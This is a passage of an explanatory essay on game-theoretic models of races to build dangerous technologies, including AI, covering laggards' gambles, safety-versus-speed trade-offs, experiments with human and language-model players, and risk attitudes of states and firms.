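In one of their numerical settings, a state that uses the strongest version it can build has an 11% chance of disaster. Suppose an attempt by the laggard has a 14% chance of ending the race, made up of that 11% chance of disaster and a 3% chance of winning. The laggard should still try if *e* is above about 0.79, because defeat is then almost as bad as disaster and the laggard expects defeat anyway.

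A state that catches up can use an equally powerful version at a much lower risk. In the same setting, catching up cuts the chance of disaster per attempt from 11% to 1%. If both states keep trying at the 1% risk and neither learns anything more, the race ends in disaster 7% of the time. If one state is still behind and tries anyway, while the leader uses the safer version, the race ends in disaster 43% of the time.

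In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the risks and the speed of learning, the effect of a gap depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the weaker technology ends the race. If this product is very low, neither state uses the technology before mastering it. In a middle range, the laggard waits until it has caught up, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If the product is high, the laggard doesn't wait, and a gap is more dangerous than a tie. The same pattern holds when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

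This differs from Anderson and Cabral's result, in which the leader plays safe and the laggard takes risks once it is far enough behind. In the race for a dangerous technology, a laggard with almost no chance of winning holds back, because its attempt would bring little except danger. The states to worry about are those with a small but real chance, such as the weaker state in Roussel and colleagues' game, which raced because cutting corners was its only real hope.

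Stafford and colleagues noted that outsiders might make such a race safer either by helping the laggard catch up or by helping the leader get further ahead, but warned against treating this as general advice. They thought reducing enmity might be better, since in their model it never increases the risk of disaster. The result also describes the safest equilibrium when there are several, so real rivals who fail to coordinate could face a higher risk. An outsider would need to know which of the three ranges the rivals were in, which would mean measuring both their hostility and the quality of secret weapons.

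### What people do when they fall behind

The July 2026 experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a race of this kind. The researchers recruited 471 people online and paired them as rival companies. Many timed out or failed a comprehension test, and the main analysis covers 338. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. When the race ended, the player with more steps won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

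The winner of a race could suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings from it. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe. Losers faced no setback, so choosing Unsafe added no risk for a player who was going to lose anyway.

The table shows what two players could expect to earn over a whole race if each stuck to one choice, and how often people chose Unsafe from the second round on.

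| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe choices observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 56% |

At 60% and 90%, this is a trust dilemma. By the formula in the third section, a risk-neutral player at 60% should play Safe only if she is at least 68% sure that her opponent will. At 90%, she needs to be only 3% sure. Yet people chose Unsafe about as often in both groups, contrary to the preregistered prediction. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. The Unsafe choices at 90% are hard to explain as a careful response to a dangerous opponent. Many players probably cared more about winning the race than about the money, or underestimated how much the risk would cost them.

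Before the race, each player also chose one of six gambles, from a sure 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This standard measure of risk attitudes didn't predict Unsafe choices. This fits the theory, in which a laggard gambles even without a taste for risk, but doesn't confirm it, because a single choice over small sums may be a poor measure of how someone feels about risk in a race.

The opponent's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose Unsafe in the main analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, as the theory of leaders and laggards suggests. But if a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, each extra step of lead raised those odds by almost a fifth.

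The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the title suggests. The researchers looked for the effect only after their registered hypotheses had failed. It barely reached statistical significance when they controlled for players' first moves (*p* = 0.048), and it didn't without that control (*p* = 0.113). In the type of regression they had planned in advance, *p* was 0.064. Because players get ahead by playing Unsafe, the experiment also can't separate the effect of being ahead from the habits that got a player there. Giving some players a random head start would separate the two.

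### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared language models with the human players in the same game. The models did not share a policy. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time. People chose it 56% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to them at 54%, but its sequences of choices were distributed differently. Individual people varied far more than repeated runs of the same model did, for most of the models.

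Race position had no consistent effect on the models either. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt described its company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63% of the time when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues thought selection could explain the reversal, since a player that often chooses Unsafe is more likely to be in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano's choices barely changed with its position.

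Changing the prompt's description from the most cautious executive to the boldest had a much larger effect, raising the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. For people, Pham and colleagues reanalysed the original data and again found almost no correlation between measured risk attitude and Unsafe play (*r* = −0.015). The measure and the prompt are different things, however, because the measure describes a person before the game, while the prompt is closer to an instruction about how to play. Pham and colleagues did find that people with different measured attitudes tended to follow different patterns over the rounds, so the measure may contain some information that is lost in the average.

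It is also unclear whether the models could follow the race. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state correctly only 22% of the time. They didn't report the same test for the models in the main comparison, which may well do better. If a model can't tell whether it is behind, its choices can't be a response to being behind.

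### From the game to governments and firms

A stylised game can show that a cause is sufficient. In the one-point example, an all-or-nothing prize is enough to make a cautious laggard gamble, so a state's gamble isn't evidence that its leaders enjoy risk. An experiment can test whether real people respond to the same cause, and the 2026 experiment gives limited evidence that they do. However, the size of the response among people playing for £2 is little guide to how a government would respond when it could lose a war.

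Every player in the experiment had a rival and the same prize for beating them, so we can't tell how often people would have chosen Unsafe without competition. A group playing alone, or for a prize that both players could win, would help answer that. The setback also hurt only the player who caused it, whereas the main worry about dangerous technologies is often harm to others.

Real rivals also know less about their position. Each player could see both players' progress on the screen, but a government has to guess how far its rival has got, and may gamble because it wrongly thinks it is behind. Decision-makers also have interests of their own. A minister who will lose office if the rival wins may gamble even when the country would do better to accept a modest defeat, and a research director may choose a safe project to protect their job. A firm, unlike a state fighting for a province, can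 often leave the race and sell something else, so coming last is less like total defeat. To learn how much these differences matter, researchers would need records of what leaders and laggards knew when they chose their projects, including the projects that failed.

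## What changes when the extreme outcome can be a disaster for everyone?

So far, whatever one state won, the other lost. Now suppose the new weapon might poison the soil of the whole province and make it worthless to both states. Even a risk-neutral state would rather avoid that, but this gives it a reason to hold back only if its own racing makes the disaster more likely.

### The two motives with a disaster

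Let *d* be the probability that a race ends in a disaster that destroys the prize for both sides. Victory still has a utility of 1 and total defeat 0, and a disaster has −*L*. If *L* is 0, a state considers disaster exactly as bad as total defeat. If *L* is 1, the drop in utility from total defeat to disaster is the same as the drop from victory to total defeat.

When the rival holds back, racing creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. The temptation becomes

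(1 − *d*)*q*(*w* − *h*) − *d*(*h* + *L*) − *c*.

The first term is the old gain from racing alone, which the state now gets only if the race doesn't end in disaster. The second term is new. With probability *d*, the state loses the half it already had and suffers the additional harm *L*.

When the rival is already racing, the danger exists anyway. If it is equally large whether one side races or both do, the defensive motive is

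(1 − *d*)*q*(*w* − ½) − *c*.

*L* drops out, like the shared cost in the RAND game. The risk of disaster weakens the motive to race a little, but only because a disaster may leave no prize to win.

A second racer may also make disaster more likely, as in Roussel and colleagues' game. If the probability of disaster rises from *d* to *d*₂ when both sides race, the defensive motive falls by a further (*d*₂ − *d*)(*B* + *L*). Here *B* is the value, before costs, of a mutual race that avoids disaster (½ for a risk-neutral state).

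The table applies these formulas to the risk-neutral rivals from the third section, with *q* = 0.9, *w* = 0.65 and *c* = 0.05.

| Danger of disaster | Temptation | Defensive motive | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +0.085 | +0.085 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% even if nobody races | +0.07 | +0.07 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% if anyone races, *L* = 0 | +0.02 | +0.07 | Prisoner's dilemma |
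| 10% if anyone races, *L* = 1 | −0.08 | +0.07 | Trust dilemma |
| 10% from each racer, *L* = 1 | −0.08 | −0.06 | Nobody races |

In the trust dilemma, each state needs to be about 48% sure that the other will hold back before it will do the same. In the last row, a second racer would raise the chance of disaster from 10% to 19%, which is enough to keep it out. The risk a state adds by racing shrinks as more rivals race. If each project independently carries a 10% risk, a sixth racer raises the chance of disaster from 41% to 47%, so it has less reason to stay out than a second racer does.

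### Safety against speed

A state can also choose how carefully to race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that can finish sooner by skimping on safety. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the technology first. The technology works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

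A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, as it does in Stafford and colleagues' race. An enmity of 1 is equivalent to an *L* of 0, and an enmity of ½ to an *L* of 1.

Suppose two teams are racing and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth the enmity *e* times the safety level, because the technology is equally likely to work whichever team wins. But cutting safety also makes disaster more likely in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. These two effects balance at a safety level of *μ*/(2*e*). If *e* and *μ* are both 1, both teams choose a safety level of ½ and the race ends in disaster half the time. If *μ* is 2 instead, both choose full safety, because the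 gap in capability is usually too large to close by cutting safety.

The highest score always wins this race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager added luck, so that a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead)),

where the lead is the difference between the two scores. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 10. They call *m* decisiveness, but it differs from *q*, because somebody always wins their race. It is closer to the exponent *r* in Tullock's formula, and a low *m* means a lot of luck.

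Their result that decisive races are usually more dangerous is easiest to see when two states know that they are equally capable. Each unit of safety a state gives up then raises its chance of winning by about *m*/4, for small cuts. Weighing this gain against the added risk of disaster, each state chooses a safety level of 2/(*me*), or full safety if that is above 1. With an enmity of 0.9, the race is perfectly safe at an *m* of 2, but it ends in disaster 56% of the time at an *m* of 5 and 78% of the time at an *m* of 10. Halving the enmity at an *m* of 5 lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 11%.

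Emery-Xu, Park and Trager proved that when states know nothing about capabilities or know only their own, a higher *m* always increases the risk, unless the risk is zero. When all capabilities are public, they proved only that the risk is higher at extremely high values of *m* than at extremely low ones. In their simulations, the risk falls slightly once *m* passes about 20.

The loser's safety can also affect the risk of disaster, as it would if both states tested dangerous prototypes along the way. In the model, states then take less care. If both projects' safety counts equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, each state chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's safety counted. This is because half the benefit of its caution now goes to protecting the rival's victory, which it values at only a tenth of its own. So a danger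 that comes from every project does little to restrain states that dislike a rival's victory almost as much as a disaster.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager thought the race for the atomic bomb showed the effect of decisiveness. Around 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans were much surer that a bomb would work. They spent heavily and ran the first test in 1945, although Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. But the United States had also entered the war by then, which raised enmity, so the effects of decisiveness and enmity can't be separated in this case.

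### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the teams' knowledge makes the race more dangerous. The table shows the chances of disaster calculated from their formulas.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
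| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability neglects safety if it is weak and takes care if it is strong. A careless team therefore wins only when all its rivals are weak too. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the danger comes from close races. To overtake the leader, a laggard has to cut its safety below the leader's by the gap in capability. If enmity is 1, this is worth doing unless it would leave the laggard with no safety. A leader that is 0.3 ahead therefore drops its own safety to 0.3, so that the laggard gains nothing by undercutting it.

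When luck is included, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that public knowledge leads states to compete less if they learn they are far apart, but to cut safety drastically if they learn they are close. In the setting they plotted, with an enmity of 0.9 and a *μ* of 1.44, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above that.

They illustrated this with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated the Soviet arsenal, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957, by contrast, showed everyone that the gap was small, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Both cases show a state hurrying when it thinks it is behind.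 They are weaker evidence about disasters, because the model is about the chance of an accident that harms everyone, and building more missiles is a different kind of risk.

### Does another rival make things worse?

In most of the cases Armstrong and colleagues studied, extra teams made a disaster more likely. Polborn (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, because in his model a loser's project can also cause the disaster.

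In Polborn's model, each player chooses how freely to develop a technology. If any player crosses an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Otherwise, the players compete for a prize, and those with freer, stronger technologies are more likely to win. Tullock's formula gives each player's chance of winning, with an exponent that Polborn calls *α*.

The danger depends only on the most reckless player, so a player who is more careful gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In any equilibrium without randomisation, therefore, all the players develop equally freely, and the player who values victory most determines the level. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to develop without restraint. If *α* is high enough, this is the only equilibrium, however little the players value winning.

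Polborn gave an example in which the risk rises in proportion to how freely the players develop the technology, and the gap between defeat and catastrophe is ten times the gap between victory and defeat (an *L* of 10). With two players and an *α* of 3, a player whose technology is 10% stronger wins 57% of the time, and the best equilibrium has a 7% chance of catastrophe. With an *α* of 30, the same advantage wins 95% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe is 42%. In both cases, each player would be better off with certain defeat and no risk of catastrophe. But no player can get that outcome alone, because its rival's project would continue if it gave up.

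With five players, the 42% falls to 32%, and with ten it falls to 21%, because a small gain in strength is less likely to beat several rivals than one, while a catastrophe is equally bad for a player no matter how many others it kills. Polborn proved that two rivals are the worst case as long as the prize is worth no more than survival. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins. With more teams, each wins less often, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it.

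Under other assumptions, extra rivals can still make a race more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, studied firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed and the risk of doom rises. They also found that above a critical market size, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though building it has a negative expected value for them. If each project carried an independent risk, an extra rival would also add danger directly. We therefore can't say whether mergers or new entrants make a race safer without knowing how a losing project can cause harm.

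### Dangers that end with the race and dangers that remain

Rivals in these models choose once, but real rivals can stop partway. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. While the leading firm is advancing, there is a chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, and this chance never falls as the technology advances. Once both have stopped, the danger ends and they keep earning from what they have built.

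A firm keeps advancing as long as the yearly percentage gain in its profits from doing so exceeds the yearly rate of disaster. Suppose advancing enlarges a firm's market by 30% a year and adds another 50% by taking customers from an equally advanced rival. The rate of disaster starts at 20% a year and grows by 40% a year. The firms stop after about three and a half years, when the rate reaches 80% a year, and by then the chance that a disaster has occurred is 78%. Without the competition for customers, they would stop after one year, with a 22% chance of disaster. The competition is wasteful because each firm counts the customers it would take from a rival that stood still, but the rival is advancing too.

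If the danger starts at 40% a year instead, the firms stop after less than two years, and the total chance of disaster falls from 78% to 63% even though the technology is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh proved more generally that a higher danger at every stage never raises the upper limit on how far the firms go, and can lower it.

The result depends on the danger ending when the firms stop. Fudenberg and Koh sketched what happens if it remains, as it might if a finished system could fail at any time. A firm then faces the existing danger whether or not it stops, and loses by continuing only if the danger grows. A danger that doesn't grow therefore can't stop the race, however severe it is. In the example above, the loss from continuing never reaches 40% a year because the danger grows by only 40%, while continuing raises profits by 80%, so neither firm ever stops.

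A higher level of lasting danger can even prolong the race, because a firm that is less likely to survive has less future profit to lose. Suppose the interest rate is 5%, and another year of racing would raise profits by 10% but permanently add one percentage point to the yearly chance of disaster. If the yearly chance is already 1%, the added danger would cut the value of each dollar of yearly profit by 14%, which outweighs the 10% gain, so the firm stops. If it is already 10%, the cut would be only 6%, so the firm continues.

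Rivals must also notice when one of them stops. In a version of the model in which each firm would happily stop at once if the other did, Fudenberg and Koh let the news of a stop arrive late. With their illustrative numbers, if news takes more than 15 years on average, there is an equilibrium in which both race until disaster, which is then certain. (The unit of time is arbitrary, and "years" is only a convenient label.)

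A modest improvement in monitoring could do harm when each firm suspects that its rival may never stop. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop. If news that a firm has stopped takes more than 2.3 years to reach its rival, there is an equilibrium in which willing firms stop together at the start, because waiting for confirmation is too dangerous. If the news takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, waiting becomes attractive, so both firms wait and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If it takes less than 0.6 years, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a willing rival will follow quickly.

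### How much danger would a single decision-maker accept?

Competition explains only part of the danger, because a single decision-maker with no rivals might also accept some risk of disaster for a large enough gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked how long such a decision-maker should run an advanced AI that raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of ending humanity.

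The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measured with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic, and doubling a person's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar. If it is 2, doubling consumption cuts that value to a quarter. Jones took a year of life in the United States today to be worth about six years of consumption. The planner should keep going until it is worth ten, the ratio of the 10% growth to the 1% risk.

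| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of use | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner never starts, whatever the coefficient, because the ratio of growth to risk is then 5 and a year of life is already worth more than that. The cut-off under the same formula is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. A planner with logarithmic utility therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk is 1%, but none if it is 2%. The decision is very sensitive to a number that nobody can measure well, and Jones said that he had made up both values.

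If the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2 or more, even unlimited wealth can't justify large risks, because utility has an upper limit. With Jones's numbers and a coefficient of 2, life today has a utility of 6 and life with infinite consumption has a utility of 7. A planner offered infinite consumption immediately would therefore accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. With a coefficient of 3, she would accept at most about 8%.

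Extra years of life don't lose value in the way that extra consumption does. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) restated the results of the published version, *The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024), for a one-time risk of extinction. The planner accepts a 33% risk with logarithmic utility, and 2% or less with a coefficient of 2 or 3. But if the technology also halves mortality, she accepts about 25% even with a coefficient of 3. In each case, the alternative is never using the technology. A planner who could make it safer by waiting, and still get the longer lives later, would have a reason to refuse the 25% risk.

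After studying how much AI risk to accept, Jones turned to how much to spend on reducing it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in most of the cases he considered, even when he gave no weight to the welfare of future generations.

All these figures assume that the planner can have a safe world by declining the gamble. If a rival is already gambling, she no longer has that option. A planner who would refuse a 10% risk of extinction may still race against a rival that has accepted it, if her own project adds almost nothing to the danger. Her caution about consumption, like risk aversion in the contest over the province, restrains her mainly when the rival holds back.

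### Which kinds of variance hold rivals back?

A technology can make a contest's outcome more extreme, which encourages rivals to race, and also more dangerous, which discourages them. The next table shows how dangerous each project must be, independently of the other, to remove the two motives to race. It assumes that a lone racer wins 90% of decisive contests, that racing costs 0.05 and that *L* is 1.

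| Decisiveness | To remove temptation, risk-neutral | To remove temptation, square-root utility | To remove the defensive motive, risk-neutral | To remove the defensive motive, square-root utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *q* = 0.2 | 1.9% | None needed | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| *q* = 0.5 | 8.8% | 2.6% | 9.6% | 9.0% |
| *q* = 0.9 | 17% | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |

The more decisive a technology is, the more dangerous it must be for rivals to hold back. If *q* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the danger must roughly double to keep risk-neutral rivals as willing to hold back as before. Jones pointed out that the worlds where AI raises living standards most are probably also those where it is most dangerous. If power and danger rise together, rivals' willingness to hold back depends on which rises faster, so a technology could become both more dangerous and harder to resist.

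With risk aversion, the level of danger at which the temptation disappears falls from 17% to under 7% at a *q* of 0.9. The level at which the defensive motive disappears barely changes.

More luck lowers *w*, so less danger is needed to remove the motives to race. If a lone racer wins 65% of decisive contests instead of 90%, a danger of about 5% is enough to remove either motive for risk-neutral rivals at a *q* of 0.9. The models of the choice between safety and speed give the same result in most cases, because more luck lowers *m* or *α*, which leads to more care.

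In a single choice, uncertainty about the size of the danger has no effect on temptation. A 10% risk is as discouraging as an even chance that the risk is 1% or 19%, because only the average enters the formula. Uncertainty can matter when a state can wait and learn. The economics of real options, which studies when to make an investment that can't be undone, predicts delay when the results are very uncertain. Suppose a project costs 4 and is equally likely to be worth 10 or nothing. Starting now earns 1 on average. Waiting a year to find out its value earns 6 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3. If the project instead has a one-in-four chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing, starting now still earns 1 on average, but waiting earns 4.

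Tan's *The Suicide Region* contrasts this prediction with the behaviour of the United States and China, which are speeding up their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Tan explains their behaviour with a game in which each side wants to move before the other. In his example, waiting earns less than starting now if a rival is more than two-thirds likely to take the prize during the year.

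## Are states and firms averse to risk when the stakes are victory and defeat?

So far, the value of *h*, which is what a sure half of the prize is worth to a side, has been an assumption. In the worked example of the third section (*q* = 0.9, *w* = 0.65, *c* = 0.05), a state isn't tempted to race alone if its *h* is above about 0.59. If its *h* is lower, the state races whatever its rival does. Real governments and firms could be above or below that threshold.

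### Risk-averse about what?

Suppose a woman invests $10,000 for ten years in a fund that is equally likely to pay 6% or 14% a year, and whichever rate it pays stays fixed for the whole period. Her utility grows with the interest rate raised to the power 1.5, so she values the fund as much as a sure rate of 10.4%. The fund's average rate is only 10%, so she is risk-seeking about interest rates. But the fund will leave her with either $17,900 or $37,100, an average of $27,500, while the sure 10.4% would leave her with $26,900. The same preference therefore makes her risk-averse about money.

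O'Neill (1998), in *Risk Aversion in International Relations Theory*, showed that an actor can be risk-averse only relative to some scale of outcomes. The scale must have equal steps, so that moving from 4 to 7 means the same as moving from 10 to 13. Money and land have such scales, but the mixture of goals in a decision about a war or an alliance usually does not. O'Neill therefore thought that many claims about risk-averse states were meaningless.

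He gave the example of political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita's theory of war, which placed the status quo midway between defeat and victory. A leader who valued the status quo above the average value of defeat and victory counted as risk-averse. But that placement is arbitrary. If an analyst splits defeat into bad, ordinary and narrow defeats, the middle outcome becomes a narrow defeat, and the same leader may count as risk-seeking.

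The shares in the model pass O'Neill's test if the prize is land, but fail it if the prize is "power", because nobody can say what half of it would be. We can still measure *h* without shares, as the lowest chance of total victory, with total defeat as the alternative, for which a state would give up a certain stalemate. A state with an *h* of 0.707 would want at least a 71% chance of victory. The arguments for the temptation and the defensive motive require only this number, so the analysis of the race still holds. But without a scale for the prize, we can't say that a mutual race leaves each side's average share unchanged, or argue that *h* must be above one half because resources have diminishing value.

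O'Neill also offered a definition that needs no scale. Suppose you can choose between an even chance of getting both a car and a boat or neither, and a guarantee of exactly one, chosen by coin toss. You are risk-averse if you prefer the guarantee. A war over the province has the same structure, since a decisive result gives a state both the north and the south or neither, while a stalemate gives it one of them. States are risk-averse in this sense if the value of the north alone plus the value of the south alone exceeds the value of the whole province. O'Neill warned that people offered left and right shoes would all seem to love risk, simply because one shoe is useless without the other. For predicting a race, though, the reason for the preference doesn't matter. A state that has no use for one bank of a canal without the other has a low *h*, whatever its leaders' temperament.

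### Why a share may be nearly as good as everything

As the second section showed, *h* is higher when each extra acre of land yields less, and it is close to 1 for a state that cares only about survival. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the long-term effects of technology, gives a third reason.

In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) asked how rivals should behave if AI were about to multiply the world's resources by a thousand. Suppose two parties each hold half of everything. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90%, the other ends up with less than a third of what it had. If the total grows a thousandfold, the party left with 10% is still 200 times as rich as before.

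Drexler used logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources is worth the same. If total resources grow by 50%, an equal share is worth 0.6 doublings of what a party has now, and a 90% share is worth 1.4. If they grow a thousandfold, the figures are 10.0 and 10.8. Drexler concluded that as resources grow, the extra gain from greed becomes hardly worth the conflict it would provoke.

But the extra gain is 0.8 doublings in both cases, and it looks small only in comparison with 10. Drexler acknowledged the problem in a footnote to a 2024 article with the same title, writing that people care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million. His conclusion therefore depends on both the logarithm and how people view the future from their present position.

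Another version of the argument depends on what the loser keeps. Suppose two sides are contesting a new prize, and each owns one unit of resources that it will keep even if it loses. The table shows *h* for three utility curves.

| Size of the new prize | Linear utility | Square-root utility | Logarithmic utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 10 units | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
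| 1,000 units | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

With logarithmic utility and a prize of 1,000 units, a state in the worked example would be tempted to race alone only if it expected to win more than 95% of decisive contests. With square-root utility, *h* never rises above 0.71 however large the prize, and with linear utility, the size of the prize makes no difference. The effect also depends on the loser receiving a fixed amount as the prize grows. If the winner always takes 90% and the loser 10%, *h* under logarithmic utility is 0.73 whatever the size of the prize.

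Abundance does not reduce the defensive motive. Drexler listed other limits to his argument, including people's desire for status and especially for power over others.

Drexler made a different case for restraint in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*. No government can be sure how its AI compares with its rival's, or whether a lead in the laboratory would bring victory in a war. American officials learned only in 2023 that a Chinese hacking operation called Volt Typhoon had been inside critical US infrastructure for years. He argued that these uncertainties will persist, make the pursuit of dominance risky, and push states towards cooperation.

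In the model, this kind of uncertainty brings a lone racer's chance of winning, *w*, closer to one half. In the worked example, even risk-neutral states hold back if *w* falls from 0.65 to 0.55, because the advantage no longer covers the cost. Drexler's second argument can therefore work without risk aversion, but it requires governments to recognise how little they know.

It also works only while the uncertainty lasts. Drexler warned that a state that came to believe it was losing might take extreme measures, such as exploding a nuclear weapon at high altitude to destroy its rival's data centres and hoping for a reply in kind. Such a state is like the laggard in the fifth section, except that its gamble could start a nuclear war.

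### Prizes that lose their value when shared

A state that generally dislikes risk can still be willing to gamble on total victory if part of what it wants can't be divided. Suppose a state with square-root utility for land also wants to be the leading power in its region, a position neither side gets in a stalemate. If leadership makes up 16% of the value of victory, *h* falls from 0.71 to 0.59, and the state is again tempted to race alone. If leadership makes up 29%, the state behaves as if it were risk-neutral.

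Outsiders can find it very hard to tell such a state from one that only wants to survive, since both may build the same weapons and say they are defending themselves.

Followers of some ideologies value each additional acre or convert as much as the last, so their *h* is ½, like that of Forethought's people with linear values.

Firms may be less cautious than states because their owners can spread risk. A shareholder with small stakes in hundreds of companies loses little if one of them is beaten, so she wants it to maximise its average profit. If she owns equal stakes in both rivals, she gains nothing when one defeats the other, and would prefer that neither spend money on the race.

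Debt can make owners seek risk. Suppose two firms compete for a market worth $100 million, and one of them owes $40 million. Its owners keep $60 million if it wins the whole market and $10 million if it gets half. If it gets nothing, the lenders bear the loss because the owners have limited liability. The owners' *h* is therefore 10/60, or about 0.17, compared with ½ if the firm had no debt. The firm's managers may be more cautious than its owners, since the job they could lose is usually their only one.

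### Leaders who can't afford to stop

A country's citizens and its leader may also value a stalemate very differently. Voters often can't tell whether going to war was sensible, because the government knows much more than they do. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) analyses a public that therefore decides whether to keep its leader based on how the conflict turned out. Judging leaders by outcomes discourages reckless wars, but sometimes removes a sensible leader who was unlucky. It also gives a losing leader a reason to continue a war that well-informed citizens would end, because she would lose office if she stopped.

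The same reasoning applies to *h*. Suppose a leader cares only about staying in office, and has a 90% chance of doing so after a victory and a 10% chance after a defeat. If a stalemate would leave her with a 70% chance, her *h* is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. If the public treats a stalemate as a failure and she would have only a 30% chance, her *h* is 0.25. Neither figure depends on the value of the province.

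Before a leader starts to race, she usually has no failure to explain, so the threat of losing office may make her cautious. Once she has spent a great deal on a programme that is falling behind, the same threat can make her continue. Downs and Rocke's argument is therefore probably better at explaining why races are hard to stop than why they start. They were writing about military interventions, though, and a failed secret research programme may do a leader less harm than a failed war that the public can see.

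### Gains, losses and the point of comparison

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers a more general explanation of why people gamble when things are going badly. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, often their current position. They tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains and to take risks when choosing between losses. Losses also count for more than gains of the same size. Levy (1997) reported in his review, *Prospect Theory, Rational Choice, and International Relations*, that people typically ask about twice as much to give up an object as they would pay to acquire it.

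A state's *h* then depends on what it compares a half share with. The table assumes that the value of a gain or loss grows with the square root of its size and that losses count double. The other numbers come from the worked example.

| The state's reference point | How it sees keeping half | *h* | Result, if its rival sees things the same way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having nothing | A gain | 0.71 | Trust dilemma, 46% trust needed |
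| Having half | No change | 0.67 | Trust dilemma, 57% trust needed |
| Having the whole province | A loss | 0.29 | Both race |

In the middle row, the state refuses an even gamble only because losing its half would hurt twice as much as gaining the other half would please it. In the last row, the state believes the whole province is rightfully its own, so it already feels the loss of half, and losing the rest would hurt less than that.

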